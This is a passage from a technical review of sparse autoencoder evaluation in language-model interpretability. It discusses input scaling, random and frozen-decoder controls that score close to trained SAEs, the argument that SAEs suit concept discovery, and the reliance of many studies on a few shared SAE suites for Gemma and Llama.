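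Rescaling an SAE's input can affect which latents it learns. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the last step of a network, which turns activations into output scores. This step may amplify one direction 100 times as much as another. If training minimises the squared error in the scores, an error in the first direction then counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second.

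In artificial data with known features, an SAE trained on such scores matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.51. When Xiao and Wilson removed the amplification without discarding information, the similarity rose to 0.91. But when the data was generated after the amplification, removing it made the match worse. An SAE's latents thus depend on the scale of its input as well as the information in it, and nobody knows the right scale for a real model in advance.

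### What the random controls show

A trained SAE's scores mean little unless an SAE that learned less would score worse. One control is to randomize the language model's weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies this control to a wide range of Pythia models. In many settings, SAEs for the randomized models had reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for the trained models.

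Such scores may reflect patterns in the text itself. Even a random network gives the same word similar activations in different sentences, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. But the result doesn't show that latents from a trained model are meaningless, since two dictionaries can have the same average score but very different latents.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four SAE designs on artificial data in 100 dimensions, with 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. They then randomised parts of the SAE without changing the language model.

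When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct well using the wrong directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and mainly found the common features.

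The artificial data have more active features per dimension than a real model's activations seem to have. They have one active feature for every 5 dimensions, whereas an SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B has one active latent for every 14, so the exact recovery rates may not apply to the published suites. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where TopK did no better against the random controls than the other designs did.

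Korznikov and colleagues used three controls on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

| Control | What is random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | Encoder and thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Starting decoder directions | Encoder, thresholds and, within a limit, decoder directions |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions | Thresholds and decoder |

Under the limit, each soft-frozen direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

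| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs and that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

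The second claim is better supported than the first. The headline comparison uses the best control for each test, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single control matches the trained SAE on every test. Across all the layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the trained SAE and the controls perform equally, because there were only three seeds per SAE.

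Results also depend on which part of the SAE a test uses. Probing and automatic interpretability depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so a random decoder affects them only indirectly, through training. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Probing accuracy was still 0.638. Guessing would score 0.5, so random encoder directions achieved more than 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance.

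The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's random starting direction, training can move the latent to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature would almost never fall within 0.8 of a random starting direction, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with u. Under that limit, probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

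Causal editing scores are uninformative in some of the other settings. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would miss the intended fact but leave all the others intact. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs and the controls all scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Their scores were similar mainly because none of them edited the model successfully.

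Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs. Their results mean that a score of 0.88 or 0.69 in a suite's documentation needs to be reported with a control. The results don't measure the quality of any published suite, because the researchers trained their own SAEs and did not test transcoders. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre GPU, so a university group could make such controls.

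### Finding concepts nobody has named

Most of these negative results come from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. A linear probe can learn the direction of a known concept from labelled examples, without any dictionary. In 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

Discovery can tolerate more mistakes than an alarm can. Suppose an investigator uses an SAE to find 20 possible reasons why a model behaves oddly, and 3 are right. The investigator can check them all with new prompts and keep those 3, whereas an alarm that was right 15% of the time would be nearly useless. It also matters less whether another training run would produce the same latents, as long as someone confirms each finding by other means.

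Some results in open and closed models fit this argument. OpenAI's researchers did not begin with a hypothesis about a toxic persona. Latent 30277 in Llama 3.3 70B linked several behaviours that seemed unrelated. The study of known and unknown names fits less well, because Ferrando and colleagues chose that distinction before they searched for latents. A probe trained on the same two groups of names might also have found a useful direction.

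SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, simple methods found spurious correlations about as well as SAEs did. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative to using SAE latents. An early demonstration used latents to remove gender bias from a classifier of biographies, but deleting gendered words also worked well.

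The defence is therefore plausible but hasn't had a decisive test. A good test would give groups of investigators who don't know the answer equal time with an SAE, a text search or a dictionary with random parts, then count the correct explanations each group finds. If the random dictionary did as well as the trained one, the benefit would come from having many examples to look through rather than from what the SAE had learned.

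### Many papers, few dictionaries

Free suites make studies easier to compare, but they concentrate research on a few models. Most of the experiments in this section used Gemma 2 or a Llama model of about 8 billion parameters. Bussmann and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues all trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. That helps when comparing SAE designs, but the results are weak evidence of which design is best for other layers or models.

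Studies that use the same SAE share its faults. If a Gemma Scope latent for deception misses some cases because of absorption, every paper that uses the latent will miss them too, so agreement among ten such papers wouldn't amount to ten independent confirmations. Default settings also lead studies to use the same SAEs. Ferrando and colleagues used the sparsity level that Neuronpedia offered for each layer, as many users would, so other studies that accept the default will depend on the same files.

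Liu and Deng show how a pattern in one model family can be mistaken for a general property of language models. In Gemma 2, the share of latents classified as semantic by their output scores is high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, it starts near zero and rises steadily. They attribute the difference to Gemma using the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, while Llama uses separate ones.

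A finding from one suite is therefore worth testing on a model from another family. If that takes too much computing power, testing it on a second SAE for the same model, trained with a different seed or by another group, can at least show whether the result is specific to the first SAE.
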